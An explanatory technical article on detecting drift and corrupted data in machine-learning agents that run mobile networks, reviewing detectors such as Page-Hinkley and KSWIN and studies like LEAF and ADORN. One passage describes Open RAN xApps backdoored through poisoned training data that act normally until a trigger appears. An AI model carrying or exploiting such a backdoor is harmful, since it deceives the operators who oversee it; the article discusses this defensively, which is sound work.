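# Detecting model drift and corrupted data in machine-learning agents that run live telecommunications networks

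## How learned models run in telecom networks, and what can go wrong with them

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network (RAN) is the set of base stations that exchange radio signals with phones. The base stations connect to the core network, which identifies subscribers, sets up their data sessions and carries their traffic to and from the internet. Equipment in both parts continually reports measurements, called telemetry, about itself and its traffic. Operators use these measurements to compute key performance indicators (KPIs), such as data volume or the share of calls that drop.

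Operators and researchers now feed this telemetry to models trained on earlier telemetry. These models forecast traffic, look for faults or choose network settings. An agent is any system that reads network data and makes or proposes decisions. It can be a forecasting model inside a control loop, a controller trained by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) or, most recently, a language model that turns an operator's written request into network settings. All of these agents depend on the network still behaving as it did in the training data and on the incoming data describing the network accurately. Either condition can fail without the software reporting an error.

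### From telemetry to a changed network

Open RAN builds the RAN from parts with standard interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment from several vendors and run third-party control software on it. It splits a base station into a radio unit at the antenna site, a distributed unit that divides radio capacity among phones, and a central unit that manages connections and links to the core. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the data that flow through this architecture.

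Control software runs on platforms called RAN intelligent controllers (RICs). The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps, which work in control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. They use the E2 interface to receive measurements from the distributed and central units and to send commands back. The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps, which work in loops longer than 1 second. An rApp has a view of the whole network through the O1 management interface and can pass policies to the xApps through the A1 interface. Researchers have proposed dApps, which run inside the base station, for loops shorter than 10 milliseconds.

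Mayhoub and colleagues describe an energy-saving rApp, by Kim and colleagues, that uses a neural network to forecast how busy each cell will be and switches cells on or off accordingly. A cell is the area that one base-station transmitter serves on one frequency band, and busy sites have extra cells for capacity. In a system of this kind, the distributed unit counts the connected phones and measures the share of its radio capacity in use. The management system collects these measurements over O1. The rApp gives the recent history to the model, which returns a forecast for the next period. If the forecast is low enough, the rApp puts the extra cell to sleep, and its phones move to neighbouring cells. The next batch of telemetry shows no traffic on that cell and more on its neighbours, and the model uses that data for its next forecast.

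A forecast that is too high wastes electricity, while one that is too low puts a cell to sleep just before a crowd arrives and slows users' connections. The agent is also harder to monitor because its actions change the data engineers would use to judge it. Once a cell is asleep, for example, they cannot observe the load it would have carried.

### Feature drift, concept drift and model drift

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the correct output. In the energy example X is the recent load together with the hour and weekday, and Y is the load in the next period. Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, start from the identity

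$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X).$$

The first factor is how often each input occurs, and the second is how likely each output is for a given input. Either can change by itself.

Feature drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a new housing estate might make high loads common at a base station where they used to be rare, while a given load history still leads to the same next value. The model may keep its accuracy, or it may lose some because its training data had few examples of high loads.

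Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a news reader's interests may change while the stream of incoming articles stays the same (Gama, 2013). In a network, a new video application might make the evening load climb faster, so that afternoon traffic that used to be followed by a load of 40% is now followed by one of 60%. The model's predictions are then wrong even for inputs that were common in its training data.

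Model drift is a loss of accuracy or a change in behaviour in a deployed model over time, whatever the cause. A study of several hundred 4G base stations, which Tziouvaras and colleagues cite, confirmed that drift occurs in cellular networks. Feature drift does not always cause model drift. A faulty software update can also cause model drift, even when neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) has changed.

Measured drift rarely fits only one of the defined types. Tziouvaras and colleagues illustrate feature drift with the signal strengths that one outdoor receiver recorded from a transmitter at a fixed position. The readings lay between −102 and −78 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) in winter and between −108 and −82 dBm in spring, when foliage weakened the signal. But for a model that infers the transmitter's position from the signal, the same reading may now correspond to a different position, which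 is also a change in P(Y|X).

*A Model Drift Detection and Adaptation Framework for 5G Core Networks* (Manias, Chouman and Shami, 2022) contains a similar overlap. Its example of concept drift is a change in user habits. On a laboratory 5G core, Manias and colleagues trained a model to predict the length of a device's next packet from the ten packets before it. The training device downloaded only small images. They then added devices that fetched larger images at longer intervals, which changed both the inputs and their relation to the next packet's length. Tziouvaras and colleagues would call this combination dataset shift. Other authors call feature drift "data drift" or "covariate shift", so two papers on drift may be about different things.

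### Four explanations of an alarm

A monitor can raise an alarm when something it measures changes. Engineers must then find the cause, because the right response depends on it.

One possibility is that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. The remedy is to retrain the model on recent data or adapt it in some other way, but some of the old data may still be useful. In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, Mahmood, Salehi and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that predicts radio interference and found that discarding all data from before a change made the predictions worse. The model has to estimate rare, extreme values, and a short recent record contains too few of them. The researchers instead kept a limited sample of old observations and re-sorted it to fit the new conditions.

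The data may also be corrupted. A counter can fail, reports can arrive late, and an attacker can inject false measurements. Many causes are ordinary. Tziouvaras and colleagues mention one team recalibrating the measuring equipment without the team that runs the model being told. Mayhoub and colleagues note that Open RAN reports throughput and data volume in kilobits where the underlying mobile standards use megabits, so switching from a megabit feed to a kilobit feed without conversion would multiply the numbers by a thousand. Retraining is the wrong response because the model would learn the error. Engineers have to repair the feed and keep the bad period out of the training set. Until the feed is repaired, the agent needs a fallback, such as a fixed rule.

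A faulty update, a wrong configuration or an intruder can also alter the model itself or the software around it. Mayhoub and colleagues describe xApps with a hidden backdoor, planted through poisoned training data, that behave normally until a certain trigger appears in their inputs. If someone has altered a deployed application, the remedy is to restore a version that engineers trust. One proposed safeguard compares the running application with a trusted reference copy, but it would not catch a backdoor that was already in that copy. In that case, engineers must go back to the training data and rebuild the model.

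Finally, the network may have changed for an ordinary reason, such as an evening peak, a football match or a planned upgrade. Errors rise for a few hours and then fall back. It is often best to leave the model alone, because a model retrained on the night of a festival fits a traffic pattern that soon disappears. An upgrade, however, can permanently change the relation the model learned, and the model then needs new data. To recognise such cases, engineers can compare the time of the alarm with management records. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, the configuration data that travel over O1 include software versions and logs of configuration changes.

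An automatic system can easily skip this diagnosis. Manias and colleagues computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the model's squared errors on normal traffic, and raised an alarm whenever the average squared error of a batch of new data exceeded μ + 2σ. Each alarm started 25 more rounds of training. Alarms fell by 81% to 84% for the second group of devices, and by 32% to 35% for the third group, whose behaviour differed most from the training data. This approach was reasonable in the laboratory because the researchers had introduced the new behaviour themselves and knew it was the cause. On a live network, the same rule would also retrain the model on falsified data. If the model learned to fit that data, alarms would fall too, so a drop in alarms is weak evidence that retraining was the right repair.

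### What an operator can watch

Five kinds of signal are available, and they differ in what they require and in how soon they arrive.

| Signal | What the operator needs | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the model | A record of the inputs on which the model trained | With each measurement |
| Outputs of the model | A record of its usual outputs | Immediately after each prediction |
| Errors | The ground truth, meaning the value that turned out to be correct | After the forecast period has passed; for some models never |
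| Actions | A log of commands and settings | Immediately |
| Service results | KPIs such as throughput or dropped calls, and a way to link them to the model's decisions | Minutes to days later |

The time between measurements can vary widely within one network. For *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023), Palaios, Vielhaus and colleagues drove four cars around a private 4G test network in southern Germany and collected data from every part of the network. Special equipment in the cars recorded signal strength every 10 milliseconds, and ordinary phones recorded it every second. The base stations reported their standard averages for load and interference only every 15 minutes. An operator who relies on those averages can check for changes only that often, however good the detection test is.

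Monitoring a model's inputs doesn't require ground truth. This is a major advantage because, as Tziouvaras and colleagues point out, new data on a live network usually come without labels. But monitoring inputs alone cannot detect pure concept drift, because the input distribution P(X) by definition stays the same.

A model's outputs may not show that it has drifted. The predictor that Mahmood and colleagues studied sets an upper bound on interference in the next time slot, so that a transmitter can reserve enough radio capacity. The bound should hold in 99% of slots. After the simulated interference changed, the bound from a model without updates held in only 59% to 75% of slots in the main scenarios, and in fewer than half when the scale of the interference changed. The bounds still looked plausible, and the reserved capacity did not reveal the problem either.

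Errors are the most direct signal, but an operator can measure them only after the forecast period has passed, which takes 15 minutes for a forecast of the next 15-minute average and a day for a forecast of tomorrow. The operator also needs an accurate baseline for normal error. Palaios and colleagues found that the common practice of splitting data at random into training and test sets can overstate a model's performance by more than a factor of two. If engineers take the normal error from such a test, the live model will seem to have drifted on its first day. The predictor built by Mahmood and colleagues met its bound in only 96.5% of slots even before conditions changed, because it had too few training samples. An alarm set at the 99% target would have signaled drift when the actual cause was a shortage of training data.

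Actions are easy to log and reflect the behavior of the agent as a whole. For example, a log would show if an energy-saving rApp suddenly put twice as many cells to sleep as it did the week before. The E2 interface adds a small check, because a base-station unit returns a failure message when it cannot carry out an xApp's command.

Operators ultimately care about service results, but many things besides the model affect those results, and some results arrive too late to be useful. Mahmood and colleagues argue that this delay is a problem for ultra-reliable links, where lost packets are meant to be extremely rare. A monitor that relies on packet errors can detect a problem only after the failures the system is meant to prevent have occurred.

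### The Page-Hinkley test

A model's errors fluctuate, so a single bad interval is weak evidence of a problem. The Page-Hinkley test adds up small excesses in error over time and raises an alarm when the total becomes large. It is based on E. S. Page's 1954 work on continuous inspection and remains a standard tool. *NOMAD* (2025) applies it to a model's errors to trigger adaptation.

Let $x_t$ be the error in interval t and $\bar{x}_t$ the mean error up to then. The tolerance δ is a small amount of worsening that the operator is willing to ignore. The test keeps a running sum and the lowest value that the sum has reached:

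$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta\right), \qquad M_T = \min_{1\le t\le T} m_t$$

It raises an alarm when

$$m_T - M_T > \lambda,$$

where λ is the alarm level. While the model is healthy, the errors scatter around their mean and the tolerance pulls the sum slowly downwards. The sum stays near its lowest value and the gap between the two stays small. When errors rise by more than δ, the sum turns upwards and the gap grows with every interval.

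A load forecaster might have a mean error of 0.10, which the operator keeps as a fixed reference, with a tolerance of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.20. While the error stays at 0.10, the sum changes by 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.01 = −0.01 per interval, so the gap between the sum and its lowest value stays at zero. If the error then jumps to 0.16 and stays there, each interval adds 0.16 − 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.05, and the gap grows to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The alarm sounds only when the gap exceeds 0.20, which happens at the fifth interval, or 75 minutes after the change with 15-minute data.

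The formula as written does not hold the mean fixed, so new errors raise the running mean against which the test compares them. If only ten healthy intervals came before the jump, this delays the same alarm from the fifth interval to the sixth. An error that grows slowly over months can raise the mean with it and stay within the tolerance throughout.

The basic test detects only increases. This is usually enough for monitoring errors, but a drop in traffic volume can also be suspicious. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) keeps two sums over the average traffic in each time window, one for rises and one for falls. It also allows a forgetting factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies the old sum at each step so that recent deviations count more.

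The alarm level has the same unit as the monitored quantity, so a value that suits one model can be useless for another. CapyMOA, a software library for learning from data streams, sets the tolerance to 0.005 and the alarm level to 50 by default. For the forecaster above, with its mean still fixed, the gap would take more than 900 intervals to reach 50, or over nine days of 15-minute data.

### Choosing the alarm level

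Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The false alarm rate is the share of checks on healthy data or models that raise an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real faults that raise one. Lowering the alarm level speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. The table continues the example and adds a second case, in which the model is healthy but random noise raises the error to 0.25 for one or more intervals, each of which adds 0.14 to the gap.

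| Alarm level λ | Delay after a lasting rise to 0.16 | Noisy intervals in a row that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 intervals (45 minutes) | 1 |
| 0.20 | 5 intervals (75 minutes) | 2 |
| 0.40 | 9 intervals (135 minutes) | 3 |

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large network. A monitor that checks a cell every 15 minutes makes 96 checks a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it raises a false alarm about once every ten days for that cell, so an operator with 10,000 cells would receive about 960 false alarms a day.

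Mahmood and colleagues cite a classical result for the cumulative-sum test, a close relative of Page-Hinkley. In theory, as the alarm level h rises, the expected time between false alarms grows at least roughly as $e^h$, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h. Raising h from 5 to 10 would lengthen the guaranteed expected time between false alarms from about 150 checks to about 22,000 but only double the delay. The result assumes it is known how the data behave both before and after the change, but on a live network nobody knows in advance how they will behave afterwards.

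Daily cycles can also cause false alarms, because bad intervals tend to come in runs. Suppose the healthy forecaster is a little worse every evening, with an error of 0.14 for two hours. Each of those eight intervals adds 0.03 to the gap, which passes the alarm level of 0.20 at the seventh, so the monitor raises a false alarm every night. An alarm level of 0.30 would prevent this, but the monitor would then take seven intervals instead of five to detect the lasting rise to 0.16. The operator could instead keep a separate mean for each hour of the day. This preserves the faster alarm, but estimating the means takes weeks of data, and someone has to be confident that the forecaster was healthy throughout.

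## Rising forecast error: four years of base-station data from a US operator

An alarm level that works for a few healthy weeks may fail over several years as phones, user habits and the network change. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2023) tracked traffic forecasts through more than four years of such changes in a large US city and its surroundings. Three of the eight authors worked at Verizon. Engineers use the forecasts to decide where to add capacity, so the study concerns forecasting models rather than autonomous agents. The same monitoring problem arises with an agent that acts on forecasts, such as an energy-saving rApp. Its operator can compute the same kind of error series and has to work out what a rise means.

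### The data and the forecasts

The data are daily logs from 4G base stations between 1 January 2018 and 28 March 2022, and each log holds 224 KPIs for one base station. Liu and colleagues use two versions of the data. One follows the same 412 base stations throughout and contains 699,381 logs. The other adds new sites as the operator builds them, reaching 898 base stations, and contains 1,084,837 logs.

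A model uses KPIs up to a given day to forecast one KPI for each base station 180 days later. The operator needs at least that long to plan, approve and build extra capacity. The researchers forecast six KPIs: the volume of data sent to phones, the peak number of active devices, download throughput, successful connection set-ups, the call drop rate, and a "gap ratio" that reflects interruptions in the stream of voice packets.

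Some of these KPIs are much more erratic than others. In the growing dataset, the standard deviation is 0.59 times the mean for throughput and 0.81 times for volume. It is 2.48 times the mean for the call drop rate and 8.52 times for the gap ratio, both of which stay low most of the time and then jump.

### A normalised error

Call drop rates are mostly below 1, while daily volumes often exceed 300,000, so raw errors for the two are not comparable. Liu and colleagues therefore use the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE). For n base stations with true values $y_i$ and forecasts $\hat{y}_i$, it is

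$$\text{NRMSE} = \frac{1}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_i-y_i\right)^2}.$$

Taking the square root gives a typical error in the KPI's own unit, and dividing by the KPI's range expresses that error as a share of the range. The researchers cite a convention under which a value below 0.1 is one sign of a very good model.

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Suppose volumes range from 0 to 500,000 and the forecasts for 100 base stations are each wrong by 10,000. The NRMSE is 0.02. If one of those forecasts is instead wrong by 300,000, the NRMSE rises to about 0.063, although the other 99 are unchanged. The extra weight suits capacity planning, where one badly wrong forecast can be expensive, but a single broken counter can also triple the NRMSE for a whole city.

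### A lockdown, a slow rise and a gap in the data

To see how models age, the researchers trained several on 90 days of data ending on 1 July 2018 and never updated them. The forecast error for volume jumped in April 2020, during the city's lockdown, and returned to normal later that year. It rose again gradually from March 2021 and peaked around January 2022. Over the whole test, CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, had an average NRMSE of 0.116 for volume, and its error was below 0.1 on 473 days.

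The same pattern appeared in models of four different types, and in models trained on as little as one week or as much as a year of data. A fault in one particular model is therefore an unlikely explanation. Corrupted data could still be the cause, because all the models used the same logs.

From mid-March to November 2020, the model overestimated traffic at busy base stations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people staying at home during the lockdown and using fixed broadband instead of the mobile network. An operator that relied on those forecasts might have built capacity it didn't need.

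The forecasts of peak users went wrong because some of the data for this KPI went missing between July 2019 and January 2020. The error of the model without updates stayed high for more than half a year. At times its NRMSE exceeded 1, far above anything the volume forecasts reached during the lockdown. On an error chart, the missing data and the pandemic both appear as a jump that lasts for months.

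An operator could distinguish lost reports from the effects of a lockdown by counting each day how many base stations deliver a valid value for each KPI. Lost reports lower that count, while a lockdown leaves it unchanged. The check fails if the collection software stores missing values as zeros, so engineers would also have to look for improbable runs of zeros.

The gap can also affect forecast error twice. Missing values first spoil the comparison between earlier forecasts and the actual values. They are then inputs to forecasts for 180 days later, in this case January to July 2020. Part of any error in the spring of 2020 could therefore come from damaged inputs but be mistaken for an effect of the lockdown.

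### KSWIN: comparing whole distributions of errors

The researchers' method, also called LEAF (Local Error Approximation of Features), detects drift, locates it among the model's inputs and retrains the model accordingly. To detect drift, it applies Kolmogorov-Smirnov windowing (KSWIN) to the daily NRMSE. Raab, Heusinger and Schleif introduced KSWIN in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020).

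The Page-Hinkley test looks for a rise in the average error. ADWIN, another common detector, compares the average error in an older window with that in a newer one, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains. KSWIN compares the full distributions. It keeps a list of recent values and takes the newest r of them as window R. It then draws r values at random from the older part of the list to form window W. For each window, let F(x) be the share of values that are no larger than x. The test statistic is the largest gap between these two curves:

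$$D = \sup_x \left|F_W(x)-F_R(x)\right|.$$

It raises an alarm when

$$D > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\alpha}{r}},$$

where α sets how readily the test treats a chance difference as drift. A smaller α demands a larger gap. Raab and colleagues use r = 30 and α = 0.0001, which gives a threshold of √(9.21/30), or about 0.554. They chose such a small α because a test that runs after every new value has many chances to be wrong. The division they write down, 0.05 by 60, gives about 0.0008, so their actual setting is stricter than their own calculation requires.

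If an operator applies these settings to daily errors, and every error after some change is larger than every earlier one, each new day adds 1/30 to the gap. The gap is 0.533 after 16 days and 0.567 after 17, so even a complete and permanent change takes 17 days to raise an alarm. A week of very bad errors adds at most 7/30, or 0.23, which is not enough to raise an alarm by itself. These settings protect against false alarms from short events, but they also miss a week-long data fault.

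Longer windows lower the threshold. With 300 values in each window, the threshold is only 0.175, so the test reacts to small differences that may not matter. Even so, it would take 53 days to detect the complete change in the example. *FLAME* (2024), which compares drift detectors, also warns that large windows and periodic data make KSWIN too sensitive. Windows of 30 daily errors cover about four weekly cycles, which limits the effect of weekends, but they are too short to average out the difference between summer and winter.

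Liu and colleagues also tried Page-Hinkley, ADWIN and three other detectors and found KSWIN the most effective on their error series. They had no list of true drift dates to score the detectors against, so they checked alarms against events they could recognise. On the volume series, KSWIN raised alarms around June 2019, December 2019 and April 2021, when the data contained major anomalies, and at the beginning and end of the lockdown.

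This check supports the claim that KSWIN detects large changes, but it cannot be used to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. In the later retraining experiments, KSWIN triggered 27 retrainings of the volume model over roughly 1,170 days, about one every six weeks. Some of those alarms may reflect smaller drifts and others may be false, but there is not enough data to tell which. The alarm at the end of the lockdown also shows that KSWIN responds to any change in the distribution, including one in which the errors get smaller, so an alarm need not mean that the model has become worse.

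### Locating the drift by feature range

An average over hundreds of base stations hides where a model fails. LEAF therefore divides the error according to the values of the inputs.

It first measures how much the model depends on each input feature by shuffling that feature's values among the samples and recording how much the forecasts worsen. Because many KPIs rise and fall together, it groups correlated features and picks the most important one from each group. It then sorts the samples by that feature, splits them into bins and computes the NRMSE in each bin. Bins with much higher errors than the same bins in the training data show where the model needs attention.

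In early 2022, an alarm on the volume forecasts led to such an analysis. The most important feature was past download volume, which represented a group of 32 related KPIs. The next most important groups concerned poor radio coverage and gaps in voice packets. Errors were more than ten times those in the training data when past volume was between 0.6 and 1.3 million on the counter's scale. The training data had no examples above 1.5 million.

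The analysis also traced most of the largest 5% of errors to suburban base stations. The researchers connect these errors with changed travel after the winter break. That explanation is plausible, but the error analysis alone does not establish it, because a reconfiguration of suburban sites or a counter fault in one type of equipment there could produce the same geographic pattern. The method gives engineers a short list of sites and feature ranges to compare with maintenance logs, which is much easier to investigate than a city-wide average.

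### Retraining on a schedule

Many operators skip this diagnosis and retrain at regular intervals. Liu and colleagues tested this practice with CatBoost on the growing dataset, replacing the old training data with the latest 14 days at each retraining. The table gives the change in average NRMSE relative to a model that was never retrained, so a negative number is an improvement.

| KPI | Every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days | Every 365 days |
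|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | −40.34% | −30.66% | −16.83% | −12.22% | −2.27% |
| Peak users | −55.36% | −43.73% | −16.12% | −0.34% | −5.13% |
| Throughput | −27.21% | −21.40% | −19.07% | −14.85% | −10.65% |
| Connection set-ups | −48.00% | −40.12% | −27.33% | −18.82% | −11.53% |
| Call drop rate | +47.79% | −0.75% | +7.89% | −4.20% | −5.97% |
| Gap ratio | −0.38% | +2.75% | +42.24% | +76.28% | +6.07% |
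| Number of retrainings | 169 | 39 | 13 | 6 | 3 |

For volume, throughput and connection set-ups, more frequent retraining was always better. Weekly retraining cut the average volume error by 40.34% but required 169 training runs. For the call drop rate, weekly retraining raised the error by 47.79%, and retraining once a year worked best. The gap ratio showed no clear pattern across retraining frequencies.

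The table's figures for the two erratic KPIs deserve caution because a later evaluation on the growing dataset gave different results. The researchers report that retraining every 90 days lowered the gap-ratio error by 2.65% in that evaluation, while the table shows a rise of 42.24%. The error for the call drop rate fell by 1.24%, while the table shows a rise of 7.89%. The volume results differ by less than three percentage points between the two. There is good evidence that retraining can do harm, but the size of the harm for a given KPI and schedule is uncertain.

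### Why recent data can make a model worse

Two weeks are a small sample of an erratic KPI. If calls drop unusually often during those two weeks, the model's next forecasts are too high. If nothing unusual happens, the training data contain no examples of a bad day. Weekly retraining repeats this risk 169 times. Volume varies less around its usual level, so two weeks of data are more representative. For volume, a model trained on two weeks performed about as well as one trained on a year and took one-eighteenth of the time to train.

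Old conditions can also return. If an operator retrains a model on 15 May 2020, the newest true values come from the lockdown, but the matching inputs are from 17 November 2019, before it began. The model learns to predict lockdown traffic from ordinary autumn measurements. It then issues a forecast for 11 November 2020, by which time the old model's error had largely returned to its earlier level. Liu and colleagues compared training periods and found that a newer training set did not reliably give a better model, because conditions after a sudden change sometimes resembled an earlier period more closely.

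Replacing all the training data makes both problems worse, since it discards old examples that may still be valid. Retraining only after an alarm doesn't avoid this. In the base-station data, retraining on the newest data after each KSWIN alarm raised the CatBoost error for the gap ratio by 44.56% across the 412 fixed sites. This result contradicts any general assumption that unnecessary retraining is harmless. Raab and colleagues argue that false alarms from KSWIN are not critical because their way of adapting a model always lowers its error, but they adapted a different kind of model.

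### What LEAF's selective retraining achieved

After an alarm, LEAF replaces some old training samples with an equal number from the whole collected record, including the newest data. It draws more heavily from the feature ranges where the model's errors are largest, and some samples can appear more than once. For erratic KPIs, the sampling weights increase with the cube of the error, so the worst ranges dominate. The researchers tuned these rules to their own data and note that other datasets may need different settings.

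The next table compares the methods with CatBoost on the growing dataset. "Triggered" means retraining on the latest data after each KSWIN alarm. The last column uses the number of feature groups that gave the best result for each KPI.

| KPI | Every 30 days | Triggered | LEAF, one feature group | LEAF, best number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | −29.00% | −30.76% | −32.09% | −32.80% |
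| Peak users | −44.56% | −50.89% | −45.75% | −51.72% |
| Throughput | −19.51% | −22.19% | −22.58% | −22.58% |
| Connection set-ups | −37.51% | −44.01% | −43.66% | −48.01% |
| Call drop rate | −3.79% | −6.79% | −1.33% | −7.15% |
| Gap ratio | −8.46% | −13.21% | −2.06% | −11.99% |

Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that LEAF consistently outperforms periodic and triggered retraining. With one feature group, LEAF did worse than plain triggered retraining on four of the six KPIs. The best version of LEAF did better on five, but an operator would have to choose the number of groups before seeing the results. Most of the improvement over monthly retraining came from retraining at better times, which the simpler triggered method also does.

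The stronger evidence for LEAF is that, across the 412 fixed sites, it never raised the error of the CatBoost models and needed between 10.3% and 76.9% fewer retrainings than the monthly schedule. It was less reliable with other models. With a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences, LEAF raised the volume error by 2.67%, while triggered retraining raised it by 14.12%. With a method that forecasts from the most similar past examples, LEAF did worse than triggered retraining on four KPIs.

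Missing data makes the peak-user results harder to interpret. With LEAF, the NRMSE stayed above 1 for only about a week in 2019, while the model without updates had high errors for more than half a year. But the "true" values for that period were damaged, so LEAF may have learned to forecast the gap. If so, the model would predict too few users once an engineer repaired the feed. Deliberately poisoned training data can mislead a model in the same way.

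### Waiting 180 days for the truth

With a 180-day horizon, an operator could not score a forecast issued on 1 March 2020 until 28 August. This delay affects some problems much more than others.

A sudden change in traffic shows up quickly in the forecast error, because each day's traffic is compared with a forecast made 180 days earlier. The first days of a lockdown, for example, immediately increase the error of forecasts made the previous autumn. A new fault in the model or its inputs takes much longer to show up. If a software update breaks the model today, or a counter starts feeding it false values, today's forecast will be wrong, but its error can't be measured for 180 days. By then, the operator may have ordered equipment based on 180 bad forecasts.

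The delay also affects how much LEAF could help a planner. LEAF's error curves improve soon after an alarm, but a retrained model's first forecasts are for dates 180 days ahead. The curves therefore appear to score the retrained model on days for which the operator would already have received the old model's forecasts. If so, the published gains measure how well retraining repairs the model, and better capacity plans would follow half a year later. Liu and colleagues also list the need for complete true values as a limitation of their evaluation.

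Forecasts a few minutes ahead can be corrected much sooner. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output every 10 minutes. The correction depends on the latest error, the accumulated past errors and how quickly the error is changing. On traffic data from Milan with artificial drift, it lowered the mean absolute error by up to 30.18%. The correction responds to false measurements as readily as to real ones, but engineers can switch it off and return to the original model's forecasts if recent measurements turn out to be corrupted.

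In *Multi-Grained Spatial-Temporal Feature Complementarity for Accurate Online Cellular Traffic Prediction*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) update the model as data arrive, using a drift monitor to select one of two update procedures. They reject retraining at fixed intervals because it takes a lot of computing power and discards earlier knowledge, the same weakness that appears in the base-station data. Their method also needs the true values soon after each forecast.

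### AIEurolens: a warning before the error is known

*AIEurolens* (Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to detect drift without waiting for errors, by monitoring how a forecasting model uses its inputs. An agent built around such a model could use the same warning. The paper won a best paper award at the GLOBECOM conference in December 2025.

The model is an LSTM that forecasts traffic from a short sequence of past values. For each forecast, an explanation method gives every past value a relevance score, an estimate of how much it contributed. A separate calculation turns the input sequence into a square grid that represents the relation between each pair of time steps, so that peaks and trends form visible patterns. AIEurolens then correlates the relevance scores with the grid to produce a list of values, $v_i$, that describes how closely the model's use of its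 inputs follows the shape of the traffic.

The drift score compares the entry for the newest data point, $v_i[0]$, with the mean of the other entries, $\bar{v}_i^{*}$, and divides the difference by the mean of the previous list:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{v_i[0]-\bar{v}_i^{*}}{\bar{v}_{i-1}}.$$

A score above a threshold, which is 10 in the published example, triggers an alarm. Dividing by the previous mean can inflate the score when that mean is close to zero, which is quite possible on a healthy network because correlations can be positive or negative. For example, if the newest correlation is 0.5 and the mean of the others is 0.1, the score is 2 when the previous mean was 0.2 but 20 when it was 0.02. The same new data would therefore trigger an alarm only in the second case.

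Fentazi and colleagues trained the LSTM on a stable period of the Milan traffic data and added gradual artificial drift to a later period. Their charts show the score crossing the threshold as the forecasts deteriorate. The paper reports no detection rate, false alarm rate or detection delay, and no comparison with KSWIN or Page-Hinkley. It calls the data 5G data, but Telecom Italia published them in 2015, before commercial 5G networks existed.

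The researchers also suggest that the pattern of correlations can reveal a cause, with erratic patterns indicating poor training and abrupt shifts indicating a change in the data. They do not test this on cases with known causes, and they acknowledge that telling minor fluctuations from real drift is still a significant challenge. AIEurolens gives an operator with a 180-day forecast an immediate warning, but there is no evidence yet of how often that warning would be wrong.

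### ADORN: learning when to retrain

The base-station results suggest that when a model is retrained matters more than how often. *ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) uses a reinforcement-learning agent to decide when to retrain the models that forecast download traffic. The agent could run as an rApp in an Open RAN system, though it does not control the network.

The agent observes the mean and variance of the current traffic, rounded to give eight possible states. Each state has its own LSTM, so training on one traffic pattern doesn't overwrite what was learned from another. For each window of traffic, the software computes the mean absolute error as a share of mean traffic. An error above 25% counts as drift. The agent then either retrains the LSTM for that state or leaves it unchanged, and receives a reward. In the table, D is the distance between the error and the threshold.

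| Error in the window | Reward for retraining | Reward for leaving the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Above 25% | 300D + 50 | −500D − 50 |
| 25% or below | −200D − 50 | 100D + 20 |

With an error of 35%, D is 0.10, so the agent gains 80 points for retraining and loses 100 for doing nothing. With an error of 17%, D is 0.08, so it loses 66 points for retraining and gains 28 for doing nothing. The largest penalty is for ignoring a large error. Over repeated trials, the agent estimates the long-term value of each action in each state and chooses the better one more often.

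Subudhi and colleagues tested the agent on eight traffic scenarios derived from Colosseum, a large emulator of radio networks. The agent went through the scenarios 300 times and made eight decisions each time. The researchers compared the agent with a policy that always retrains and one that chooses at random.

| Policy | Retrainings per eight decisions | Forecast error late in training |
|---|---|---|
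| Always retrain | 8 | 15–16% |
| Random choice | about 4.1 on average | 18–19% |
| ADORN | 4–6 at first, 1–3 later | 17–18% |

By the end, ADORN retrained 63% to 88% less often than the policy that always retrains, and its error was about two percentage points higher, which is a useful trade for an operator that pays for every training run. It also did slightly better than random choice, with fewer retrainings.

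The two baselines are weak, however. Always retraining necessarily uses the most resources, and no operator would retrain at random. Retraining at random still kept the average error well below the 25% limit, so the limit was not hard to meet in these scenarios. Testing a policy that never retrains would have shown whether retraining was necessary, and testing a monthly schedule or a KSWIN trigger would have allowed a comparison with existing practice.

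The most revealing missing baseline is the rule "retrain when the error exceeds 25%". In every case, the reward table gives a higher reward for following this rule than for breaking it. The rule would need no extra information, because the software has already computed the error by the time the agent chooses, whereas the agent has to infer from the mean and variance whether the error is likely to be high. The agent could still outperform the rule by learning that some retraining is useless in the long run, but only a comparison with the rule could show this.

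The experiment also removes much of what makes drift difficult. The researchers shuffled the order of the traffic segments in each round, so the agent never encountered a slow rise like the one in the US data from March 2021. The forecasting models saw the same eight scenarios repeatedly, and retraining may have fallen later partly because the models had already learned them. Subudhi and colleagues acknowledge that the small table of states limits the method on traffic patterns the agent has not encountered.

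The reward also does not depend on the cause of an error. If a failed counter raised the error to 60%, ADORN would earn 155 points for retraining on the bad data and lose 225 for leaving the model alone. To avoid this, the operator would have to check the data before the agent decided, or add an action that stops the forecasts and calls an engineer.

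## Detecting drift without true values: phone localisation and radio-link monitoring

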